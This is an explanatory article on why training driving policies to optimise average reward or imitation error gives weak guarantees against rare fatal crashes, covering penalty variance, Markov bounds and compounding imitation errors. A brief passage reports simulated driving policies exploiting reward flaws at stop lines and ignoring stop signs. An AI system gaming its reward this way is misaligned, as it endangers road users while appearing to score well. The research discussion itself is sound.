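# Why optimising average performance gives weak guarantees against rare, dangerous failures in learned driving

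## How driving policies are learned and which failures matter

An automated vehicle builds a picture of its surroundings from cameras and, in many designs, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). The driving policy is the part of the system that turns this picture into a planned movement. It determines when the car brakes, whether it overtakes and which vehicles it lets in at a merge.

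For decades engineers wrote driving policies by hand, as rules with settings that they tuned after simulation and road tests. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) reports that this tuning takes a great deal of time and that the rules carry over badly to new situations. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) adds that merging and giving way are negotiations with other road users, and that there are too many possible scenarios for hand-tuning to produce more than a simplistic policy. A learned policy, usually a neural network, instead gets its parameters (numerical weights) from training.

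Driving models have grown much larger since 1989, but training still optimises their average performance. That year, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a network with four neurons in its hidden layer, learned to steer from camera images and a human driver's steering on 150 metres of road. Kuutti and colleagues report that it then steered elsewhere for up to 22 miles without human intervention. NVIDIA's current driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of video, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026).

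### Imitation

Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, starts from a log of human driving. Each entry pairs a situation with what the driver did in it, and training adjusts the network until its output lies close to the driver's. A standard way to write the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments. The state $s_i$ is the information available at moment $i$, which may be nearby vehicles and their speeds, the lanes and the traffic lights, or the raw camera images. The action $a_i$ is what the human driver did. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a function from states to actions, with parameters $\theta$. The double bars measure the distance between two actions, for instance the gap in metres between two paths, and squaring makes a large gap count for more than several small ones. Some developers instead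 maximise the probability that the network assigns to the human's action, but they still average over the recordings.

Each of the $N$ moments in the training data has weight $1/N$ in the average. At ten samples a second, 115,000 hours of driving contain about four billion moments, and a one-second emergency swerve accounts for ten of them.

Imitation has problems besides rarity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that human drivers differ from one another, and that even one driver will act differently in the same situation on different days, so imitation often can't achieve a very small error. The errors that remain can also build up. On the road, the network's output affects which state comes next, whereas in training the recording continues regardless of the output. A car that has drifted half a metre towards the kerb has a view that careful drivers seldom recorded, so its next output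 is likely to be worse. Kuutti and colleagues call this a distribution shift between training and operation.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can do without the human example. The policy drives, usually in simulation, a reward function scores the result, and training moves the parameters towards behaviour that scored well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write the objective as an expectation, which for a finite list of possible trips is a weighted sum:

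$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\bar{s}\sim P_\theta}\big[R(\bar{s})\big]\;=\;\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{\bar{s}} P_\theta(\bar{s})\,R(\bar{s})$$

The record of one trip or manoeuvre, $\bar{s} = ((s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_T,a_T))$, lists the state and action at each of $T$ steps, and $R(\bar{s})$ is its total reward. $P_\theta(\bar{s})$ is the probability that the trip unfolds in exactly this way when the policy with parameters $\theta$ is driving. The expected return, $\mathbb{E}[R(\bar{s})]$, is the average total reward over all the trips the policy might make, weighted by their probabilities.

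Nobody can list every possible trip, so training runs a batch of them and averages the rewards. In the merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use as their test case, one trip lasts about 250 steps, or 25 seconds at ten decisions a second.

Two policies can have the same expected return and behave quite differently. A policy that earns a return of 1 on nine trips in ten and 0 on the other has an expected return of 0.9, and so does a policy that earns 0.9 on every trip.

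In the imitation objective, the recorded situations stay fixed whatever the network does. In reinforcement learning, the probabilities $P_\theta$ depend on the policy, so a policy that keeps steering into awkward positions meets the consequences during training and loses reward for them. This is an advantage over imitation, but reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience, which Kuutti and colleagues describe as its main weakness. It needs even more when the reward arrives only at rare events, such as a collision or a completed journey. Engineers can instead give a small reward at every step, but then someone has to decide how to weigh a smooth lane change against a late arrival.

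The driverless taxi company Waymo distinguishes open-loop simulation, which replays recorded traffic regardless of what the car does, from closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding vehicles react to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) treats closed-loop simulation as essential for reinforcement learning and for exposing the driving policy to rare events, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway, before they occur on the road.

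Developers combine imitation and reinforcement learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues initialised their policy by imitation, then improved it by reinforcement learning against simulated traffic. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the technical report on the first Alpamayo model, describes the same order, with rewards for the quality of the path, the quality of the model's written reasoning and the agreement between the two. Waymo relied heavily on manual driving data in its earlier years, but by late 2025 its driverless mileage far exceeded its manual mileage. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation and training on improved versions of moments when its own fleet drove poorly. Tesla relies mainly on imitation. Its *Article 39* page describes the core of its supervised driving system as a neural network that learns to imitate safe,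 high-quality human driving. Selecting good drivers changes which recordings go into the average but not how much weight a rare moment in them receives.

### Where the learned parts sit in current vehicles

The older design divides driving into modules. Perception locates objects, prediction estimates where they will go next, and planning, which is the driving policy itself, picks a path. Engineers specify what information passes between the modules. An end-to-end system replaces these modules with jointly trained networks that map sensor data directly to motion. Tesla is a prominent advocate of this approach. In October 2025, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasted the company's single network with the modular, sensor-heavy systems of most competitors, as reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

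Waymo places itself between these designs. It found that using a separate model for each job (such as pedestrians, cars, or the moment a light turns green) became unmaintainable at scale, so it consolidated them into a few large ones. It also rejects the pure end-to-end network because people cannot easily understand how such a network reaches a decision. In the system Waymo described in 2025, the components exchange learned numerical representations, so a training signal can pass through the whole model. The model also produces explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path.

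Vision-language-action models, the newest type, extend models trained on images and text to output movements as well. Alpamayo takes in video from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text. It produces a written explanation and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, identify a hazard that older designs did not have, which is that the car may obey a passenger's instruction to reverse or overtake when it should refuse.

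Developers use the largest of these models as teachers to train smaller ones that run in cars. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo as a set of cloud-side teachers for models that fit on a vehicle's computer, and it expects the first production cars with such models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Waymo also compresses large teachers into smaller onboard models. Its system pairs a fast component, which fuses sensor data for immediate reactions, with a slower vision-language component for unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the slower component can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Compressing a teacher is again largely imitation, with the large model in place of the human driver, and the small model is usually trained to minimise average error over whatever examples the developer chose.

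Some cars on sale also use hybrid systems. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA's software uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and runs a classically designed safety system in parallel. The human driver remains responsible.

All of these are companies' accounts of their own products. They are good evidence of how a system fits together but not of how well it works, and Waymo's two posts do not give its reward function. Still, the accounts are detailed enough to show which parts of a system are trained to optimise average performance. In a modular car, this may be confined to one component, such as pedestrian detection, while a hand-written planner decides how to respond. In an end-to-end car, one training process shapes everything from the image to the path. *Alpamayo-R1*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, calls end-to-end systems trained by imitation "brittle in safety-critical long-tail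 scenarios where supervision is sparse". The long tail is the great variety of situations that each occur very rarely.

### How rare a fatal crash is

Human driving provides a benchmark for learned driving policies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died in motor vehicle crashes in 2025. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The rate for January to June 2026 was lower, at 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November. The full-year figure is a fairer benchmark because fatality rates tend to be lower early in the year. In each year from 2014 to 2025, the first-quarter rate in NHTSA's *Early Estimate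 of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) was below the full-year rate.

The conversion is short:

$$\frac{1.10}{100{,}000{,}000}=1.1\times10^{-8}\ \text{per mile},\qquad 10\times1.1\times10^{-8}=1.1\times10^{-7}\ \text{per ten-mile trip}$$

That is one death in about 91 million miles, or about nine million ten-mile trips. At 30 miles an hour, a policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 12,000 on each trip, so the human rate corresponds to roughly one death per 110 billion decisions.

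These figures count deaths, and one crash can kill several people, so the probability of a fatal crash is a little lower. They include pedestrians and others outside the vehicle who die within 30 days, so they measure the harm associated with a mile of driving rather than the risk to a passenger. They also average over very different conditions. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimated rate was 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. A taxi fleet that operates in only a few cities has its own mix of roads and speeds, so the national rate gives only the order of magnitude.

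### Rare failures and two meanings of functional safety

A rare failure is a dangerous error whose probability per trip or per mile is too small for it to show up in ordinary training or testing. Which errors count as rare depends on how much driving the developer can observe. A developer with a few test cars would probably miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 miles, while Waymo's fleet, at 200 million miles, would have encountered it about two thousand times. Even 200 million miles of average American driving, however, would include only about two deaths.

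A rare failure is also different from a rare situation. A policy may respond well to a burning vehicle but fail on an ordinary left turn because of an unlucky combination of glare, speed and a half-hidden cyclist. Developers can list strange situations and train on them, but failures in ordinary-looking situations are harder to list in advance.

Such failures threaten what is usually called "functional safety", a term engineers use in two senses. In ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, it means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of those systems, such as a failed sensor or a memory fault that corrupts a steering command. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it more loosely, for a policy that does not cause accidents. In their examples, the planned path must not leave the roadway or come close to where another vehicle will be at nearly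 the same time.

A car's sensors, processor and software can all run as their engineers intended while its learned policy pulls out in front of a motorcycle. The ISO 26262 certification that NVIDIA cites covers DriveOS, the operating system on the vehicle's computer, at the standard's most demanding level, but it does not assess driving behaviour such as merging. For its Alpamayo models, NVIDIA cites ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and offers the models' written reasoning as material for safety validation.

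The training objectives matter for accidents in the looser sense. Both objectives are averages, one over billions of recorded moments and the other over simulated trips, and a developer can optimise either to an excellent value. The fatal errors that people most want to exclude occur on about one trip in nine million. What can we conclude about the rarest and worst trips from an excellent average?

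## The argument that averaging over trips cannot secure safety

In an October 2016 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a policy with an excellent expected return may still drive recklessly. They also argue that the obvious fix, a heavier penalty for accidents, makes training too noisy to work.

Their example is overtaking. An attempt without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly it does so. An attempt that ends in an accident has a return of −r, where r is a large penalty. Accidents have probability p. The argument then runs as follows:

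1. An accident enters the expected return only through the term −pr.
2. If pr is negligible, training may favour a reckless policy that overtakes more often over a careful one that sometimes gives up. To keep the accident probability at p or below, r must be much larger than 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, r must be far more than a billion.
3. With a penalty of that size, the variance of the return is about pr², which is larger than r itself. Training estimates the expected return from a sample of trips, and a high variance makes the estimate unreliable.
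4. On average, about 1/p trips pass before one accident occurs, so any algorithm that learns by optimising expected return needs at least that many.
5. Subtracting a baseline, a standard way to reduce noise in training, does not help, because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.
6. Therefore safety has to come from hard constraints outside the learning process.

A hard constraint is a limit that the planned path may not break, regardless of the reward. In the paper's design, a learned part chooses aims such as speed and which vehicles to let in, and a fixed planner finds a path within the limits.

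The paper supports this argument with algebra. The authors did not train a policy with a huge accident penalty and show that it failed. Their merging trial relied on proprietary software and data, and they call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

### Why a large penalty makes the return noisy

The third premise rests on a short proof, Lemma 3 in the paper. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average square, and the other attempts can only add to that:

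$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]\ \ge\ pr^2$$

The other attempts have returns between −1 and 1 and a total probability of $1-p$. The average return therefore lies between $-pr-(1-p)$ and $-pr+(1-p)$, and its square is at most $(pr+1-p)^2$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-(pr+1-p)^2\ \approx\ pr^2$$

At r = 1/p, the first term is 1/p and the second is less than 4. For p = 10⁻⁹, the variance is then at least a billion minus four, whereas returns between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1. The approximation is also good at much smaller penalties, as long as r is well above $1/\sqrt{p}$, which is about 32,000 here.

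Training uses the return to decide how to change the policy. The method in the paper, policy gradient, works with a policy that assigns a probability to each possible action. After each trip it computes

$$R(\bar s)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_1\mid s_1)+\dots+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_T\mid s_T)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is a direction in parameter space, and a step in that direction makes the trip's actions more probable. Multiplying by the return reinforces the actions of good trips and discourages those of bad ones. The average over enough trips points towards a higher expected return. But an accident with a penalty of 10,000 pushes the parameters about ten thousand times as hard as a successful overtake, so the direction computed from one batch depends mostly on whether that batch includes an accident.

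### Two overtaking policies

Suppose that a careful policy completes 90% of its overtaking attempts and has an accident with probability 10⁻⁹. A bold policy completes 99% and has an accident with probability 10⁻⁵. Completing the manoeuvre earns 1, giving up earns 0 and an accident costs r. The expected returns are

$$J_{\text{careful}}=0.90-10^{-9}r,\qquad J_{\text{bold}}=0.99-10^{-5}r$$

With a penalty of 1,000, the bold policy has a higher average return than the other policy, 0.98 compared with 0.90, although it crashes ten thousand times as often. With a penalty of 10,000, its average return is slightly lower, 0.89 compared with 0.90. The variance of the bold policy's return is then 10⁻⁵ × 10,000² = 1,000.

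The standard error, the typical error of an average over n attempts, is √(variance / n). To detect a gap of 0.01 with any confidence, the standard error should be at most about half the gap, or 0.005. With a variance of 1,000, that takes 1,000 / 0.005² = 40 million attempts, about 400 of which end in an accident. The table extends the calculation to other penalties.

| Penalty r | Careful policy's expected return | Bold policy's expected return | Variance of bold policy's return | Attempts per policy for a gap of two standard errors |
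|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.980 | 10 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 1,000 | 40 million |
| 100,000 | 0.900 | −0.010 | 100,000 | 480,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.899 | −9.010 | 10 million | 410,000 |

A small sample would mislead an engineer who had chosen the penalty of 10,000. The true average return of bold attempts is 0.89, but almost no batch of 1,000 attempts gives a figure near that. About 99% of batches contain no accident and average about 0.99, which is better than the careful policy's average. A batch with one accident averages about −9.

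As the penalty grows, the number of attempts in the last column of the table levels off near 4/p, or 400,000, which is enough for about four accidents by the bold policy. This is because a larger penalty increases both the gap between the two policies and the noise, and beyond a certain size both grow in proportion to r. The variance in Lemma 3 therefore partly reflects the size of the penalty, but at any penalty we still need to see some accidents, which is the fourth premise.

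### How large the penalty has to be

The first premise is true by the definition of an average. The second is a worst case. For two policies that earn $g_b$ and $g_c$ on average before any accident penalty, with accident probabilities $p_b$ and $p_c$, the break-even penalty is

$$r^{*}=\frac{g_b-g_c}{p_b-p_c}$$

The two policies score equally when the penalty equals the riskier policy's gain in reward divided by the difference in accident probability. In the overtaking example, this is 0.09 divided by 0.000009999, or about 9,001. The rule that r must far exceed 1/p would require a penalty more than 100,000 times as large if p is the careful policy's 10⁻⁹. If p is instead the riskier policy's accident probability, a penalty near 1/p is necessary only when that policy gains nearly a full point of reward.

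Training, however, searches over a vast number of policies, not just two. One of them might complete 91% of attempts with an accident probability of 10⁻⁸. Compared with the careful policy, it gains 0.01 and raises the accident probability by 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the break-even penalty is about 1.1 million. The penalty has to exceed the largest such ratio among all the policies that training could reach, and nobody knows that ratio in advance. Since ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1, no policy can gain more than 2, so a penalty of 2/p makes any policy with an accident probability of p or more worse than one that never crashes. The paper's rule is therefore a reasonable precaution for someone who knows nothing about how much progress can be gained by accepting more risk.

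Control theory has a more favourable result for a simpler setting. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that a finite penalty can make every optimal policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, and that larger penalties keep this property. The threshold for the penalty depends on the ordinary rewards, how far into the future the policy's objective extends and how long an unavoidable failure takes to arrive, but not on the probability of an accident.

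One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, but if it falls off, it gains 1 point per second until it hits the ground and breaks. If the objective looks about one second ahead and the fall takes one second, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 points. If the fall takes five seconds, the threshold is about 295, because it grows exponentially with the delay. A driving objective with a short horizon would have the same weakness when a crash becomes inevitable several seconds before it happens.

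These penalties are small because the proof assumes deterministic motion, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. An unsafe choice then leads to failure with certainty, so the difference in accident probability between unsafe and safe choices is 1, and the break-even penalty is similar in size to ordinary rewards. On the road, a risky overtake usually succeeds, so the difference is tiny and the penalty has to be much larger. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances if some policy can withstand all of them. Where no policy can, they expect penalties to be harmful and suggest an explicit limit on risk instead. Mixed traffic is probably such a case, since another driver can hit even a car that is driving safely.

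Two other papers calculate sufficient penalties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares the most reward the system could collect between an unsafe action and the resulting violation with the least it could collect by staying safe forever. It then sets the penalty high enough that the safe action always has the higher return. *ROSARL* (2023) defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, a definition that still works when that probability can't be zero. It derives an upper bound on the necessary penalty, which it calls the Minmax penalty.

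All three results describe the optimal policy, which training may never find. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and that their analysis no longer holds when a neural network represents the policy. They also cite a benchmark in which simple penalty methods outperformed an algorithm built for safety constraints. So a penalty can work in practice, but it can be too large as well as too small.

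### Which parts of the noise are avoidable

Lemma 3 bounds the variance of the raw return, but not of every estimator of the expected return or its gradient.

Engineers can estimate the ordinary reward and the accident probability separately. With a penalty of a billion, the careful policy's return has a variance of about a billion, and measuring its average to within 0.005 would take 40 trillion attempts. Measuring its completion rate to the same precision takes about 3,600. Separate estimates prevent rare accidents from obscuring the information about ordinary driving, but the accident probability itself remains hard to measure.

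Other sampling methods can help with that. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that plain random sampling is typically inefficient for well-designed systems because they fail so rarely. It develops two algorithms that learn which simulated conditions lead to failure, sample those conditions more often and correct for the oversampling. The algorithms estimate how often a finished system fails rather than train a policy, but they show that the variance in Lemma 3 comes from one way of sampling.

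The premise about baselines is stronger. A baseline is a number subtracted from the return before the result multiplies the gradient direction. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action taken. If nearly every attempt earns about 0.9, subtracting 0.9 leaves only the informative differences. But a fixed baseline does not help with rare, enormous penalties. In the overtaking example, subtracting the bold policy's average of 0.89 changes the accident's return only from −10,000 to −10,000.89.

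A baseline that varies with the situation could do better, because it could already be low just before a likely crash. The authors reply that estimating it would be just as unstable. That is convincing for accidents that have nothing in common, but less so for those with a recognisable lead-up. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator in which one network controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. They also trained a value network, which predicts the future return from the current situation and serves as a varying baseline. It gave low values to taking a sharp corner too fast and to standing in the path of a moving vehicle. A value network can learn to recognise the approach of a common type of crash from many examples, but it has no examples of a type that never occurred in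 training.

### Whether training needs 1/p trips

The fourth premise is also the easiest to test, because simulation has become very cheap. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors, at less than $5 per million kilometres. At that price, a billion ten-mile trips, or 16 billion kilometres, would cost under $80,000. The 2016 paper treats a sample of that size as unwieldy, but it is now manageable with a simple simulator.

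Most accidents in such a run also happen early, because the expected wait of 1/p depends on how the policy currently drives. A bad policy produces plenty of crashes to learn from, but they become rarer as it improves. After 100 million simulated steps (summed over all the simulated road users), the Gigaflow vehicles still left their lanes and crashed in a test with a blocked road. They merged reliably only after 100 billion.

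Gigaflow also concentrates its training on informative moments by discarding up to 80% of its samples, those in which the chosen action turned out as well as the value network predicted. The reward penalises collisions, running red lights and harsh movements, so the policy learns from more than crashes. The trained policy drove an average of more than three million kilometres between incidents.

That figure is much better than the 2016 argument would suggest, but it is weak evidence about road safety. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured it in their own simulator with reduced noise, and with the same network controlling every other road user in a safety-first setting. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo, which used simulated drivers of another design. The researchers judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.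 They attributed the rest to the benchmark, for instance because the scenario started with two road users already overlapping. They had largely left out perception and had not yet transferred the policy to a real vehicle.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a later attempt with similar methods, in which policies were trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for use there. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions in constructed tests, but they fell short of Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. When all the other drivers in training behave like the policy itself, the simulation may never produce accidents with less cooperative drivers, even if it runs for a billion trips and satisfies the count of 1/p.

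A policy can also learn from events short of a crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward that only penalises collisions scores a near miss the same as a safe pass. That wastes information, and Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that training needs near misses as well as crashes. If a policy has a thousand near misses for every crash, it needs only a thousandth as many trips to encounter a near miss as to encounter a crash. Learning from near misses helps to the extent that whatever reduces them also reduces crashes.

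Developers can also place the policy directly in dangerous situations instead of waiting for them, but it can still learn almost nothing from them. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports a test on 300 hazardous scenes with ReCogDrive, a driving model that had learned by imitation. For each scene, the training method draws a group of possible paths, scores them and reinforces those above the group's average. If all the paths score the same, the model does not change. Even with 32 paths per group, only 26.3% of groups produced any change, and only 1.3% contained a safe path that scored above average and so could be reinforced. The result concerns one model and one reward.

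### A wrong optimum and a noisy estimate

The 2016 argument combines two problems that need different fixes. In the overtaking example, with a penalty of 1,000, the objective favours the bold policy despite its accidents. A few thousand attempts are enough to establish that ranking, and more data or a better algorithm would only make training more certain to choose the bold policy. With a penalty of 10,000, the objective ranks the policies correctly, but the estimates are so noisy that it takes tens of millions of attempts to tell which policy is better. Better sampling can help in that case, and the objective doesn't need to change.

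In a survey of accidents in machine learning, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) made a similar distinction between a wrong objective and one that takes too many resources to evaluate often.

There is good evidence that wrong optima occur in driving research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the reward functions of published driving studies. Using a break-even calculation like the one above, it finds the crash rate at which each function would score driving the same as leaving the car parked. If a completed trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 1,000, driving scores better as long as fewer than one trip in 1,001 ends in a crash. For ten-kilometre trips, that is about one crash every 10,000 kilometres. The average American driver has one police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres, according to a figure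 cited by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues.

Nine reward functions allowed the calculation. Seven of them gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to not setting out at all. Even the strictest of the nine would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody, and all came from research papers rather than commercial fleets, whose reward functions are mostly secret. Even so, these researchers set their penalties far too low for real roads, so the noise that a correct penalty would cause never arose.

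The way they chose the penalties helps to explain this. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned policy drove satisfactorily. An engineer who watches a few thousand trips will probably never see a crash that happens once in 100,000 trips, so this process gives no reason to raise the penalty for it.

Low crash penalties have a practical justification early in training, when a policy crashes so often that a realistic penalty would teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding this by starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to the true value as the policy improves and crashes less often.

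The optimal policy can be wrong for reasons other than the size of the accident penalty. The policies trained for Tartu also exploited flaws in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and ignored stop signs. A larger collision penalty would not necessarily correct either behaviour, particularly in a simulator where other vehicles make way.

### What follows about constraints outside learning

The premises support a narrower conclusion than the authors draw. If trips arrive as they would on the road, only crashes provide information about safety, and training optimises average return over trips, then learning to avoid an accident with probability p per trip takes on the order of 1/p trips. This seriously limits a developer who relies on road driving, but it doesn't show that the remedy must lie outside learning, because each of those conditions can change while the policy remains entirely learned.

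The paper's constraints illustrate the gap in the argument. An engineer who forbids paths that come close to another vehicle's predicted position must already know that closeness is dangerous. The same knowledge could enter training as a penalty for driving too close, which would give feedback on thousands of ordinary trips. The argument does show that knowledge about rare accidents has to come from something other than counting them, and a hard constraint is one way to build it in.

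The better reason to use a constraint is that it applies on every trip, including in situations that training did not cover. A penalty only influences what the policy learns, and a neural network may still produce a bad action in a case unlike its training data. This difference in assurance would remain even if the training estimates had no noise.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have kept their conclusion while changing how they obtain training data. Both work at Mobileye, a driver-assistance and automated driving company that Shashua heads. Mobileye now develops its driving policy through self-play among simulated road users, a method it calls Artificial Community Intelligence. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* presents Shashua's account of this method under the heading "Billions of Simulation Hours Overnight". The company still assigns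 safety to a separate layer that reacts quickly. A slower system makes the decisions that require reasoning about the whole scene and that Mobileye describes as not affecting safety. In May 2026 the two men returned to the subject in "Why learning from data gets harder in the tail", an essay listed on Mobileye's *Physical AI* page.

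## What a good average score says about rare cases

Even if a developer knows a policy's average score exactly, that score gives an upper bound on how often the policy crashes that is far looser than road safety requires. The bound also holds only for driving similar to the driving the developer measured.

### The limit that an average sets

Let $C$ be the cost of a trip, which is zero for a perfect trip and never negative. For any threshold $a>0$, Markov's inequality gives

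$$P(C\ge a)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}$$

Trips with $C\ge a$ contribute at least $a\,P(C\ge a)$ to the average, and the other trips contribute at least zero, so the average is at least $a\,P(C\ge a)$.

If the average penalty is 0.001 per trip and the penalty for a crash is 1, up to one trip in 1,000 could end in a crash. If those crashes were fatal, the death rate would be about 9,000 times the human rate of roughly one death in nine million ten-mile trips.

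Two policies can share this average and have very different tails:

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an ordinary trip | 0.001 | 0 |
| Crashes, at a cost of 1 each | none | 1 in 1,000 trips |
| Average cost over all trips | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.1% of trips | 0.001 | 1 |

The last row is the conditional value at risk, which some training methods optimise instead of the overall average.

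If a fatal crash still has a cost of 1, the developer would need an average cost of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per trip to guarantee, from the average alone, a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers. One slightly harsh stop with a cost of 0.001 would equal the total cost allowed over about 9,000 trips.

A larger crash penalty tightens the limit, but the limit may still be nearly the same for a safe policy and a dangerous one. With a penalty of 10,000 in the previous section's overtaking example, no attempt returns more than 1, so 1 minus the return is never negative, and it equals 10,001 for an accident. The careful policy's average return is 0.90, so 1 minus the return averages 0.10, which limits accidents to 0.10 / 10,001, or about one in 100,000 attempts. The bold policy's average of 0.89 gives almost the same limit, even though it crashes once in 100,000 attempts and the careful policy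 crashes once in a billion.

Average imitation errors have the same weakness. The best data-scaling result in *Alpamayo-R1* is an average error of 0.874 metres. By Markov's inequality, up to a quarter of the model's paths could have an error of at least 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. The true share is probably much smaller, but the average alone doesn't show that.

### Errors that build up away from the training data

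An imitating policy can also drift away from its training data, as described earlier, but its developer measures the average error only in situations that a human driver reached. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse the policy could do once it drives itself. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability per step that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the expert's situations. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost $J$ of a drive of $T$ steps satisfies

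$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. One factor of $T$ comes from the $T$ chances to make a first mistake. The other comes from the drift that may follow, which can make every later step go wrong too.

On a ten-mile trip with 12,000 decisions, a policy with an error rate of one in a million has at most a 1.2% chance of making at least one mistake. If mistakes stayed isolated, there would be an average of 0.012 per trip. The quadratic bound, however, allows an average extra cost of 144 per trip, equivalent to more than 14 seconds of completely wrong driving.

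This is a worst case, although some problems do reach it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learned policy drives, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action, and training continues on all the data collected so far. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the policy's own situations, the bound becomes

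$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within two seconds, or 20 steps, the extra cost on the ten-mile trip is at most 0.24. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a mistake can't be undone, as with a crash. Both bounds are also on the average cost, so Markov's inequality still applies to them.

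Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary imitation can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth if training maximises the probability of the expert's actions. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Human drivers' actions vary, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can then be unavoidable without further conditions.

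*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows the build-up directly. It tested six published driving models on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. Four of the models also had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that mostly judges short plans made from recorded situations. On NAVSIM's turns, 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded. When the same four models had to drive the simulated turns, they completed 9% to 68%, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient.

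One of these models, called garage, planned a path more than a metre from the human driver's in 2% to 3% of frames when it started from the driver's positions inside a junction. When it continued from its own positions, it did so in 12% of frames.

The errors behind failed turns were small. Gao and colleagues rotated each plan in 71 failed turns by the car's current heading error, typically less than two degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued only three.

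Training a policy on its own driving helps considerably. A lane-keeping model not designed for junctions completed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training it on human recordings raised this to 51%, and a further stage based on DAgger raised it to 76%. Leaving out the examples from the policy's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators.

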